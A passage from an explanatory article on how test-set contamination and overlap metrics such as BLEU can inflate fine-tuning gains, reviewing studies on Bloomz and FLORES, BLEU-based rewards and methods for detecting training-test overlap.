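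After this further training, the contaminated models were ahead by more than 2 points in all but one reported case, and by as much as 4. With ordinary fine-tuning, they gained no such advantage on other tests of the same skills, so the lead did not reflect greater skill. With reinforcement learning, they kept some of the advantage on those other tests.

These gaps are small. The researchers' formula gives a margin of error of 3 or 4 points on the 1,319-question maths test, so the pattern across models is stronger evidence than any single gap.

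Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues got a partly different result in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026). They trained models of up to 344 million parameters from scratch on text containing varying numbers of copies of a maths test. Fine-tuning on the clean training set made the test solutions less probable for models trained on more than ten copies, apparently because the models forgot some of what they had memorised. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because this one used smaller models and spread the test copies throughout general training instead of placing them at the start of an extension.

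Neither study used translation, but the first suggests that a developer could search a fine-tuning set thoroughly, find no test items, and still get an inflated gain because those items were in the base model's earlier training data.

### Bloomz and the FLORES sentences

FLORES is a widely used translation test built from English sentences about news, travel and other subjects. It now covers more than 200 languages, according to *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025). Every sentence has a version in each language, so researchers can test translation between any two languages.

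Bloomz is a multilingual model fine-tuned on a large mixture of tasks. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), which introduced the model, lists FLORES among the training data. Tan and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter version of Bloomz with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose developers have not reported training on FLORES. They had both models translate 997 FLORES sentences in every direction between 15 languages.

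Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU into eight languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. Llama reached 30 to 40 in only a few directions, mostly between widely used languages. To check whether Bloomz was simply an excellent translator, Tan and colleagues tried it on two other collections of Indian-language translations:

| English into | FLORES | PMIndia | Mann-ki-Baat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | 75.44 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
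| Odia | 69.21 | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| Tamil | 87.55 | 0.11 | 0.82 |

A change of subject matter might lower a competent translator's score somewhat, but it would not reduce it from 88 to 0.1. Tan and colleagues don't describe the failed translations, so Bloomz may have answered in the wrong language or format instead of translating badly. In either case, its FLORES scores are almost no evidence of how well it translates other texts in these three directions. Bloomz may translate reasonably well into French or Portuguese, which Tan and colleagues did not check in this way.

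The FLORES scores depended mostly on the target language. Bloomz scored near zero when translating into Bambara, Ewe, Fon, Kikuyu and Maori, whatever the source language. It had not trained on Ewe or Maori, yet it scored above 10 and beat Llama when translating from them into a few other languages. It can't have understood much of those sentences, so something in them, such as a name or a number, probably prompted it to reproduce a translation it had memorised.

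### Different wording, same remembered translation

Tan and colleagues then tested whether Bloomz needed the exact source sentence. They had Llama translate the Portuguese, Assamese and Bambara versions of FLORES into other languages, which produced new source sentences with roughly the original meaning. Bloomz translated these into Tamil, and the researchers scored the results against the FLORES Tamil references.

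For five widely used languages, including English and Chinese, Bloomz scored above 60 when the new sentences came from Portuguese, which Llama translates well. When they came from Assamese, Llama's versions were much worse, but Bloomz still scored 45 to 50. One Chinese sentence made from Assamese should have said that two people were at a safe distance from a spacecraft's thrusters, but Llama's version read, in English, "Tea and Tea Four Leaves maintain a safe distance from telepaths". Bloomz recovered very little from sentences made from Bambara, which Llama could hardly translate.

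The researchers also asked Llama to paraphrase the original sources directly. In Vietnamese, the paraphrases shared much more wording with the originals than the sentences made from Portuguese did (62.6 BLEU against 30.8), but Bloomz scored lower on the paraphrases (62.2 against 79.4). So the amount of shared wording doesn't explain how much Bloomz remembered, and Tan and colleagues did not establish what does.

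When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their maths problems or changed the numbers, by contrast, the contaminated models lost their entire advantage. These models were much smaller than Bloomz and had to reproduce long solutions, which may have made their memorisation more fragile. A paraphrase test that exposes memorisation in a small maths model could therefore miss it in a translation model.

A high score on paraphrased sources is also hard to interpret without other evidence. The reference is still a correct translation, so a good translator would score well too. The test is informative about Bloomz only because the model's results on other texts suggest it can't translate into Tamil.

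### Replacing names

Tan and colleagues noticed that Llama's translations often preserved names even when they did not preserve the rest of the sentence. So they replaced names, dates and numbers in about 640 FLORES sentences, either one item per sentence or all of them, and kept the original reference translations.

Keeping the references makes the results hard to interpret. For example, the reference might be "the brazilian has played 53 matches for the club and scored 24 goals", while the altered source describes an Argentine with 78 matches and 19 goals.

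| Output | Right for the altered source? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| the brazilian has played 53 matches for the club and scored 24 goals | no | 1 |
| the argentine has played 78 matches for the club and scored 19 goals | yes | 0.45 |

A model that ignored the changes to the source and reproduced the reference would keep its full score, while a perfect translator would lose more than half of its score. If only the nationality in the source were changed, a perfect translation would score 0.84.

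Bloomz's scores fell by 5 to 10 BLEU points when the researchers replaced one item and by 10 to 20 when they replaced all of them. Llama's fell by about 5 and 10 points on average, and by as many as 15 for some language pairs. Tan and colleagues recommend name replacement as a way to detect memorisation, but the losses in Llama, which was uncontaminated, undermine this recommendation. Bloomz's larger drop could mean that unfamiliar names disrupted its recall of memorised translations, or that it copied the new names into translations it otherwise remembered.

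*Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, corrects the problem by changing the references as well. GPT-5.5 rewrote 200 FLORES sentences to suit particular places, such as Mongolia or Switzerland, while keeping their structure. People who knew the language and had lived in the place then checked the new sources and English references. A model that translates well no longer has to lose points. The scores of most of the 32 models changed by less than 2 BLEU points, including Llama-3.1-8B, which gained 1.4.

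Two models lost far more, with Aya-expanse-8b falling by 8.9 points on average and Seed-X-PPO-7B, a specialised translation model, by 9.7. Chen and colleagues checked the translations of the rewritten sentences for words from the original references. These two models produced few such words, and not markedly more than the others did. So the two models may have learned the subject matter, style or sentence structure of FLORES without memorising whole sentences.

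A manual check gives this explanation some support. A reader found 21 errors each in Seed-X's and Qwen3.5-9B's translations of Chinese sentences rewritten for China, yet Seed-X scored 41.9 BLEU and Qwen 37.3. The samples were small and had only one reader, and some models may simply be worse with local names. The study didn't include Bloomz, so it can't show whether the method would detect a model known to have trained on FLORES.

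### BLEU up, COMET down

Tan and colleagues also contaminated a model themselves by fine-tuning Llama on FLORES sentences in 11 languages. They used only pairs with English on one side and trained until the model had memorised much of the material. They then tested it on the same sentences in every translation direction, including those not used in fine-tuning, such as French to Tamil.

BLEU rose by up to 16 points in most of the new directions, but translation into Vietnamese and Swahili were the main exceptions. Llama had not been trained on the French and Tamil sentences as pairs, but it had been trained on the Tamil ones as translations from English. A developer who trains on one language pair and tests on another could therefore have a contaminated test even if no sentence pair appears in both sets.

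COMET fell for every direction except those into Maori and Xhosa, where the original Llama's translations were already so poor that there was little room to get worse. Tan and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model recited some references and translated the remaining sentences worse than before. They did not test this sentence by sentence, but invented numbers show how it could happen for 100 sentences of equal length:

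| | Share of 4-grams matching the reference, before and after | COMET, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 recited sentences | 10% → 100% | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| 90 other sentences | 10% → 8% | 0.85 → 0.83 |
| All 100 | 10% → 17.2% | 0.85 → 0.842 |

When a model recites a memorized reference translation, it can gain many n-gram matches, because even good translations usually share few 4-grams with the reference. It can gain much less on COMET, since a good translation already scores close to the maximum. A few perfect recitations can therefore raise the overall BLEU score even when translations get worse across much of the test set, but they can't offset that decline on COMET.

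When BLEU rises and COMET falls after a fine-tune, the model may have memorised text or become a worse translator. But both scores can also rise when the training data is contaminated. In Kocyigit and colleagues' experiment, the learned metric improved along with BLEU, probably because the planted items were a small part of the training data and the models also trained on other text. Llama's fine-tune, by contrast, used only FLORES, which is closer to what happens in a narrow fine-tune.

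Tan and colleagues did not report testing the fine-tuned Llama on fresh sentences. Some of its BLEU gain may have come from learning FLORES vocabulary and phrasing, which would also help on new sentences from the same source. Its COMET score fell, so a general improvement in translation is unlikely, but the fall doesn't show how much of the BLEU gain came from reciting memorized translations and how much from learning the FLORES style.

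### Whether the target text is enough

Kocyigit and colleagues found that training on target sentences alone barely raised a model's score. For English to German, 100 copies of the target sentences added only about 2 points, whereas 100 copies of both the source and target sentences added almost 17. Tan and colleagues concluded that the inflation comes from remembered target text. The findings are compatible because the two studies exposed their models to the targets in different circumstances.

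In the target-only condition, the model was trained on the German references as ordinary text, without prompts or the English sources. It might have memorized a reference, but it had not been trained to produce that reference when asked to translate a particular sentence. Tan and colleagues' Llama was trained on each target sentence as the answer to a request to translate its English source, so it learned both the sentence and when to produce it. A French or Chinese version of the source was then often similar enough to the English for the model to produce the same target sentence.

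Kocyigit and colleagues ran a further test that supports this explanation. They planted the source and target sentences as separate pieces of text, without marking them as translations of each other. This inflated the score more than planting the targets alone, and the effect was stronger when the two appeared in the same training batch. Presenting them together in the test format had the largest effect. Memorizing the target seems to help mainly when the model has also learned some link to it from the source.

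Tan and colleagues also found that BLEU rose more for translation into English than out of it. They take this as further evidence for target memory, but the number of repetitions may explain it. Llama was trained for three passes over sentences that paired English with ten other languages. If each pass used every pair in both directions, Llama was trained to produce each English sentence 30 times and each Tamil sentence only three times.

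Researchers could test the role of the target text by fine-tuning three copies of Llama on the same Tamil sentences. The first copy would train on the Tamil alone, the second on the Tamil as answers to requests to translate the wrong English sentences, and the third on the correct pairs. If the link to the source matters, only the third copy should improve much at translating French versions of the sentences into Tamil.

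## Cases where a higher overlap score came with better output

Training a model towards a higher BLEU score can improve its answers. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewarded models when their answers overlapped with good references, and the models then did better on tests that don't count overlap. By contrast, when Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own test sentences, its BLEU score rose while its COMET score fell.

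Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning. For general instructions, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between answers. Collecting those choices is expensive, so Chang and colleagues used BLEU as the reward instead.

### BLEU as a reward

For each instruction, the training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers.
2. A program calculates each answer's BLEU score against a reference answer.
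3. The program compares each score with the average for the group:

advantage = (BLEU of this answer − mean BLEU of the group) / standard deviation of the group

4. The training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

Suppose one of the eight answers scores 0.05, one scores 0.15 and the other six score 0.10. The training then favours the 0.15 answer, although it shares little with the reference. The training only needs BLEU to rank answers that the same version of the model wrote to the same instruction. That version had the same exposure to the references' style when it wrote each answer, so this is a fairer use of BLEU than comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

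Chang and colleagues took 50,000 instructions, mostly writing tasks, from Tulu 3, a public training collection. They ran the untuned model on each and kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B shows how much this selection matters. After training on the 1,000 hardest instructions, the model averaged 45.3 out of 100 on four benchmarks. It averaged 40.7 with 1,000 random instructions and 33.4 with 1,000 easy ones, slightly below the untuned model's 34.3. A low starting BLEU score may often mean the model ignored or misunderstood the instruction, which leaves more room for improvement.

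### Agreement with people's choices

Before training any models, Chang and colleagues checked how often people preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score. They used about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, and had other models write the reference answers.

| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
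| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, references from five strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

BLEU with five references scores close to the reward models, but a baseline that uses only length reaches most of the same score. BLEU scores 9 points above that baseline, and the larger reward model scores 12.5 points above it.

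In one comparison, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, with the answer in both Ukrainian and English. The preferred answer had a heading for each language and gave the correct figure of 6.1 billion. Its overlap score was 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the other answer. The matching words reflected both the requested format and the correct figure.

On the Reddit questions, ROUGE agreed with people less than half the time. Overlap may have worked better on Chatbot Arena because the references were stronger and models wrote both answers in each pair. Overlap scores still agreed poorly with users on maths and reasoning, where a correct answer can take many forms.

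### Better answers on other tests

Chang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on four benchmarks of varied instructions, including many from real users. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers. The table shows average scores out of 100. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same 5,000 instructions and references as reinforcement learning, either for one pass or for the same 1,250 training steps.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
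|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The starting Llama model had already had one pass of fine-tuning on all 50,000 examples, because the original base model could barely handle requests.

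BLEU nearly matched the learned reward on the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it on Llama. Training with a random reward barely improved the 7-billion-parameter model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains came from the information in the BLEU scores and not from the training procedure itself.

However, training with BLEU was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. For each model, one of the two fine-tuned versions had a higher average than the BLEU-trained one. The experiment is stronger evidence for using good references than for training with BLEU.

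AI judges can favour style, so two of the researchers also compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They had not set up the comparison and didn't know which model wrote which answer. Across 120 pairs, one researcher rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good 67.5 per cent of the time, and the other did so 52.5 per cent of the time. Those figures include ties, so the second researcher preferred the reward-model-trained version's answer in the other 47.5 per cent of pairs. The results suggest the two rewards worked about equally well, but they don't show whether people preferred either model to the untuned one.

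Checking individual claims against web searches gives more direct evidence about content. On questions for historians, the searches supported 49.4 per cent of the BLEU-trained model's claims and 45.0 per cent of the reward-model-trained model's. The BLEU-trained model also had a higher share of supported claims on two other sets of questions. The check doesn't show whether an answer addressed the question, and it too left out the untuned model.

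Some of the benchmark gain probably came from learning to respond to the prompt at all. When asked for headlines about a new source of bio-energy, untuned Qwen wrote about counting fruit with Python, while both trained versions supplied headlines. Whether tuning adds knowledge or mostly brings out what a model already knows is disputed, but a user who wanted headlines is better off in either case.

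### What made overlap informative

The quality of the references mattered a great deal. In another test with 1,000 hard examples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 with the original Tulu 3 references, 42.4 with references from Claude-3.7-Sonnet, and only 34.6 with references from Gemini-2.5-Pro, practically the same as with no training. People had written 45 per cent of the references in the larger pool that the Tulu 3 references came from.

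Gemini was stronger than most of the other models that supplied references, so its poor result probably has more to do with length. Its references averaged 670 tokens, but the model being trained could write at most 512. A good reference for this purpose therefore has to be correct and also something the model could reasonably produce.

The variety of the instructions also helped. Fixed headings or stock sentences can raise BLEU across a collection of X-ray reports, but they would help much less when one instruction asks for a poem and the next for a business letter. Training can still lead a model to overuse stock phrases. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27 per cent of its answers with "Certainly!", which appeared in under 1 per cent of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that the training amplified a tendency Qwen already had.

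The final condition is that the benchmarks did not reward overlap with the training references. If the researchers had reported only BLEU on more Tulu 3 examples, the result would have been open to the same doubts as the radiology gain.

### Better translations, less control

Fine-tuning can improve one ability while weakening others. In *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on up to 89,000 human translations between English and German, Russian or Chinese. General translation quality, measured with COMET, usually improved. They did not report BLEU, so the study can help show whether narrow fine-tuning improves translation, but not whether an overlap score would have detected the improvement.

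They also tested three things that language models can do when given suitable text in the prompt:

- **Formality.** German has formal and informal words for "you". After seeing five examples in the prompt, the untuned LLaMA-7B used the informal form correctly 98.2 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning on 18,000 translations, this fell to 86.2 per cent, even though German-to-English COMET kept improving up to 36,000.
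- **Context.** A Russian pronoun for an object can be masculine or feminine where English needs "it", so the translator may have to look back several sentences. Falcon-40B's accuracy on such passages fell from 91 to 85 per cent after the same amount of training.
- **Technical text.** With five example translations in the prompt, LLaMA-7B's COMET score on English-to-Russian text about COVID-19 slipped from 0.8308 to 0.8234.

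More training data generally made these losses worse. Translation of idioms held steady or improved, so fine-tuning did not weaken everything.

Stap and colleagues gave the models no examples in the general test, where fine-tuning helped, and five in the technical test, where it hurt slightly. The untuned models may have lost points in the general test partly because they had no example of a finished translation, which would have inflated the gain from fine-tuning. The two tests also differed in subject matter, so only a general test with examples in the prompt could show whether this happened.

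To prevent the losses, the researchers mixed 89,000 translations with 89,000 passages of ordinary news commentary, which resemble the text used in a model's general training. The table shows changes from the untuned LLaMA-7B. The middle column gives the largest loss from training on translations alone.

| Measure | Translations only | With ordinary text added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, formal German | −0.198 | −0.025 |
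| Accuracy, informal German | −0.110 | −0.007 |
| Accuracy, German passages needing context | −0.073 | +0.021 |
| Accuracy, Russian passages needing context | −0.075 | −0.035 |
| COMET, technical English to Chinese | −0.022 | +0.009 |

General translation quality also rose. Average COMET was 0.7903 before fine-tuning, 0.8145 after training on 178,000 translations and 0.8182 after training on the mixture, which had the same number of examples. Most of the difference between the two fine-tuned scores came from English to Chinese. Better translation therefore did not require the losses.

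Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) compares Gemma 3 with a version fine-tuned for translation. Professional translators marked each error and its severity, and found clear improvements for most language pairs, in line with the automatic scores. From English to Marathi, the 27-billion-parameter model's error score fell from 4.7 to 3.1.

### Partial gains on noisy text

In *MTNT* (2018), Michel and Neubig fine-tuned translation models on Reddit comments, which contain slang, typing errors and emojis. A single pass through the training data raised BLEU by 3.17 to 7.96 points, depending on the language pair. The models still failed on very noisy sentences. Michel and Neubig show three French sentences whose English translations remained inadequate after fine-tuning, including one that was incoherent.

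These results are compatible because most of the text isn't very noisy. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) cites Michel and Neubig's estimate that only 2.18 per cent of the English words in one part of the collection are misspelled. A model can gain many n-gram matches by learning informal vocabulary, and a few badly garbled sentences hardly affect BLEU because it pools counts across sentences.

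The gain carried over to new text. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Robustness via Data Augmentation* (2019), fine-tuning on the same collection raised BLEU on its test set by 5.65 and 6.03 points for the two directions between English and French. On a later, less noisy test set, the gains were 5.44 and 2.68, so one direction kept almost all of its improvement and the other less than half. Both test sets contain informal text, so some of the remaining gain could still come from style.

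Stronger models had less to gain from fine-tuning. *CUNI System for the WMT19 Robustness Task* (2019) reports that it raised the score of an older type of neural network by 7 to 8 BLEU points, but suggests that sufficiently strong models may not need fine-tuning for this kind of noise. In the 2024 comparison, GPT-3.5 did best, ahead of two translation models fine-tuned on the Reddit data.

### Lower scores and preferred answers in Marathi

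Automatic scores can also miss an improvement. Khade, Jagdale and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using LoRA PEFT Tuning*, fine-tuned small Gemma models on 52,000 instructions and answers translated into Marathi with Google Translate. The scores that fell afterward came from five tests of classification and reasoning, such as choosing the cause of an event or the answer to a science question, rather than from measures of overlap.

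After fine-tuning, the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-2B got worse on all five tests, including hard science questions, where its score fell from 0.721 to 0.637. An older Gemma model improved on two tests and declined on three. But when the researchers compared answers to 150 open questions, they preferred the fine-tuned models' answers more often than the originals'.

The two results probably measure different things. The original models sometimes answered in English, which a reader who wants Marathi would penalize heavily but which doesn't affect a multiple-choice score. Khade and colleagues conclude that the models became better at writing Marathi and worse at reasoning.

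Their examples show why a preference for fluent Marathi needs a separate check for accuracy. When asked for India's longest river, one original model named the Narmada and explained its answer in English, while its fine-tuned version correctly named the Ganges. Another fine-tuned model answered in Marathi that the longest river is Nalanda, the site of an ancient university.

### Fewer failures or better summaries

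In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Report Summarization*, Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned T5 Small, a 60-million-parameter model, on two collections of news summaries. They used several measures, which helps show where a gain came from. Besides overlap, they measured topic similarity, which compares the mix of subjects in the summary with the mix in the article and ignores the reference.

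| Measure | Kaggle news, before and after | Newsroom, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 → 0.19 | 0.07 → 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.18 → 0.31 |
| BERTScore | 0.87 → 0.89 | 0.85 → 0.88 |
| Topic similarity to the article | 0.78 → 0.86 | 0.58 → 0.60 |

On the Kaggle collection, the summaries moved closer to both the references and the articles, so part of the gain probably came from content. On Newsroom, BLEU nearly tripled but topic similarity hardly changed, so most of that gain could come from matching the references' wording or choice of details. The small rises in BERTScore are inconclusive, since even random and relevant Reddit answers differed by only one to three points on it.

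Topic similarity is a crude measure, because a summary can reverse the article's main claim and still cover the same topics. Nobody rated the T5 summaries by hand, so Rallapalli and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning consistently improved them is stronger than this evidence supports.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained Llama 7B on 6,263 documents from the US National Archives, without any summaries. The share of invalid summaries, such as those containing computer code, fell from about 36 to 15 per cent, and average topic similarity rose from 0.69 to 0.78. Once they removed the invalid summaries, however, the untuned model scored higher, at 0.89 against 0.83 for the tuned one.

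The fine-tuned model therefore failed less often, but its usable summaries were no better on this measure. They may not have been worse either, because removing invalid summaries left a different set of documents for each model, and the untuned model may have succeeded mainly on the easy ones. The untuned model also scored slightly higher on AlignScore, which estimates whether a summary agrees with its source, but many invalid summaries received high AlignScores too.

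### Telling these gains from inflated ones

The size of an overlap gain does not reliably show how much the output improved. T5's BLEU score rose slightly more on Newsroom than on the Kaggle collection, although the evidence for better content is much weaker on Newsroom. The Reddit translators gained up to 8 points but still failed on the sentences where improvement was most needed.

BLEUBERI gives the strongest evidence of a real gain because its models improved on new and varied tasks under a different kind of score, while random rewards did not produce this improvement. Its failure with Gemini's references also shows that the usefulness of overlap depends on the reference text. TranslateGemma has more direct human evidence because professional translators compared the tuned model with the original and marked specific errors.

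Even a real gain applies only to what someone has tested. Stap and colleagues' models translated better on average but became harder to steer, and the Marathi models wrote more acceptable answers but did worse on most reasoning tests. A developer who needs a formal letter in German, or a correct answer to a science question in Marathi, could reasonably prefer the untuned model.

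## How to test whether a gain is real

The Nepali study had no prompted baseline and the radiology study had no clinical score. Either would have been easy to add and would have made the gains much easier to interpret. An evaluator can make such measurements in order of effort, starting with those that need only the existing test set and ending with expert review. Each measurement scores the original and fine-tuned models on the same items with the same version of the score. Repeating the fine-tune with several seeds also helps.

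### Preparing both models equally

The cheapest check is a prompted baseline, first with only a description of the format and then with a few training examples added.

Liu and Koehn (2026) used a baseline of this kind in *RT-SFT*. They fine-tuned models to rewrite text in four styles, including Shakespearean English and expert medical prose. Their baseline used the same prompt without fine-tuning, plus examples similar to the sentence to be rewritten. They scored style with a trained classifier and content with BLEU, and the fine-tuned models did considerably better. But the BLEU references were in the target style, so part of the content score could still come from style.

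A prompted baseline can be too low if the prompt is poor or the model is too small to follow it. The evaluator should try several prompts on the validation set, because the developers probably tried several training settings. The baseline can also be too high if examples chosen for their similarity to the test item contain the reference itself, as happened with commit messages.

When prompting isn't enough, the evaluator can fine-tune all the models on the same task data before comparing them. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They define "training on the test task" as using knowledge of a test's task during training, for example by adding question-and-answer templates, without using the test items. They consider the practice legitimate, but it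 makes models hard to compare.

They compared models trained before and after November 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Then they fine-tuned every model and compared them again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. In another experiment, they used only the older models and fine-tuned one copy of each. The table shows average differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between models whose general training used the same amount of computation.

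| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after fine-tuning all models | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned older models' lead over untuned copies | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further fine-tuning both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead disappeared once every model had the same preparation, and the researchers could create a similar lead by preparing only some of the older models. Memorised test answers are an unlikely explanation. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, they led by only 0.1 and 1.2 points when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, but by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the same questions had lettered options.

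This method helps a developer choose between base models, but it doesn't directly help compare a model before and after fine-tuning, because giving both versions the same training would make them the same model. For that comparison, the developer can train a control copy on data that teaches the format without the task. In *Fine-Tune on the Format*, Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) did something similar with partly trained models that could often identify the right answer but couldn't give its letter. Fine-tuning on a separate set of multiple-choice questions improved their scores on all but one of the tests.

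For the X-ray model, researchers could fine-tune a control copy on the same reports paired with the wrong X-rays. It would learn the headings and stock phrases but not which findings go with which images. If its BLEU score came close to the properly trained model's, most of the gain would come from format and style. But mismatched pairs also teach a model to ignore the image, so the control could read X-rays worse than the original model and make the properly trained model look better than it is.

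### Outputs that need no understanding

The evaluator should also score outputs that take no skill to produce, such as the same typical report for every patient, a retrieval baseline and, as in RECOM, the model's own answers paired with the wrong questions.

Copying the input is another important baseline whenever the input and output are in the same language. Suppose a model has to simplify "the physician administered the medication to the patient at noon", and the reference is "the doctor gave the medication to the patient at noon". The unchanged input has 1-gram to 4-gram precisions of 8/10, 6/9, 5/8 and 4/7, so its BLEU score is 0.66, although it simplifies nothing. A fine-tuned model that scores 0.60 might have made useful changes that differ from the reference, or it might have garbled the sentence.

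If a fine-tuned model doesn't beat the best trivial baseline, such as copying or using stock phrases, its score is no evidence that it has learned the task. Its output may still be good, since readers preferred GPT-3's news summaries despite their low ROUGE scores. Beating the baselines is only modest evidence of skill, because a model can outscore each of them by combining stock phrases with some copying.

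### Searching for overlap

Next, the evaluator compares the test set with the fine-tuning set, checking inputs against inputs and references against references. Current practice often leaves out the references. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items in several ways, and a language model reviewed the 190 closest pairs. They found no contamination, but compared only the task descriptions. A similar search would have missed many of the repeated translations in the hieroglyphic data.

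The simplest search looks for exact matches after removing differences in capitals and punctuation. A second kind looks for shared n-grams, often runs of 13 words. It can use a yes-or-no rule, or measure the share of n-grams two texts have in common with Jaccard similarity:

J = (n-grams in both texts) / (n-grams in either text)

One small edit can lower J a lot in a short text. "There is no evidence of pleural effusion or pneumothorax" has seven 3-grams, and the version without "no" has six. They share four of the nine distinct 3-grams, so J is 0.44. A search for 13-grams can't find either sentence, because neither has 13 words.

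The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a threshold of 0.95 for removing duplicates within the training data and a threshold of 0.80 when one of the texts comes from a test. The lower threshold catches more possible contamination. The report acknowledges that the method can miss paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents.

Shared boilerplate causes false alarms. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a 13-gram search that first removes very common words, exam instructions and other standard text. It also ignores any 13-gram that appears in both a test and that test's own training set. The second step is sensible when searching web text for leaked tests, but not when checking a narrow fine-tune. Developers usually fine-tune on the test's own training set, so the search would ignore the repetition they need to find.

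To catch paraphrases, the evaluator can use a neural model to turn each text into a vector, then calculate the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The right threshold depends on the model and the subject. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) raises its threshold to 0.8 and uses a language model to check some of the matches, because texts about computer security share so much terminology that they tend to look similar. *DecomposeRL* (2026) uses 0.90, along with a Jaccard threshold of 0.7.

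Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured how well such rules work. She searched 16 collections of maths problems for items from six tests, and two reviewers judged 594 pairs without seeing their similarity scores. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that were genuine contamination, and recall is the share of genuine pairs that the rule flagged. Both figures come from collections that were not used to set the rules.

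| Rule | Precision | Recall | Items removed from all collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match or many shared n-grams | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Mostly a language model's verdicts | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

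No cosine threshold gave both high precision and high recall. In a separate check of individual training items, a threshold of 0.80 would have removed 59 items, 52 of which were false alarms. Using a language model to judge likely matches worked much better. The recall figures are probably too high because they count only pairs that at least one search method had found.

Xin's definition of a false alarm needs adjusting for overlap scores. Her reviewers counted two maths problems as distinct if they shared a template but had different numbers, which makes sense when the score depends on the answer. But two X-ray reports that differ only in a measurement share most of their n-grams, so a model trained on one can score well on the other. For BLEU or ROUGE, the evaluator should treat such reports as overlapping.

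False alarms also do less harm here than in Xin's setting, where filtering training data discards useful examples. Wrongly setting aside test items only makes the test smaller, although a very aggressive filter would remove most routine cases and leave an unusually difficult test.

Filters meant to remove test problems from training data can miss most paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for programming problems that matched test problems in substance but not in wording. They then applied filtering methods published by several AI companies. No single method removed more than 6.5 per cent of the matches.

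Even a thorough search covers only the data the evaluator can see, which often excludes the model's general training data. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) reports this limit well, describing a 13-gram search of one public collection and noting that the search cannot rule out paraphrases, leaked answers or exposure through private data.

### Clean items and new sources

Once the evaluator has identified the overlapping items, they can score the model before and after fine-tuning on the clean subset. The gain from fine-tuning matters more than either score, because both scores should be lower if the clean items are simply harder, as may have happened with the hieroglyphs. If the gain is smaller on the clean subset than on the full test set, overlap probably contributed to it.

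Test items can show an inflated gain even when the training data contains no copies or reworded versions of them. Spiesberger and colleagues wrote reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them. Its accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent, both on the items with reworded versions in the training data and on the others. On TrueDetective, a related test, accuracy stayed between 28 and 30 per cent. The model had apparently learned something about MuSR's type of question that helped with new MuSR items but not with similar problems elsewhere.

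The TrueDetective result is weak evidence, because guessing would score about 24 per cent and the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. In another experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on reworded programming problems also raised accuracy on a related programming test, from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent. So training on near-copies sometimes improves performance on related problems. They recommend reporting results on a related test where the model scores well above chance.

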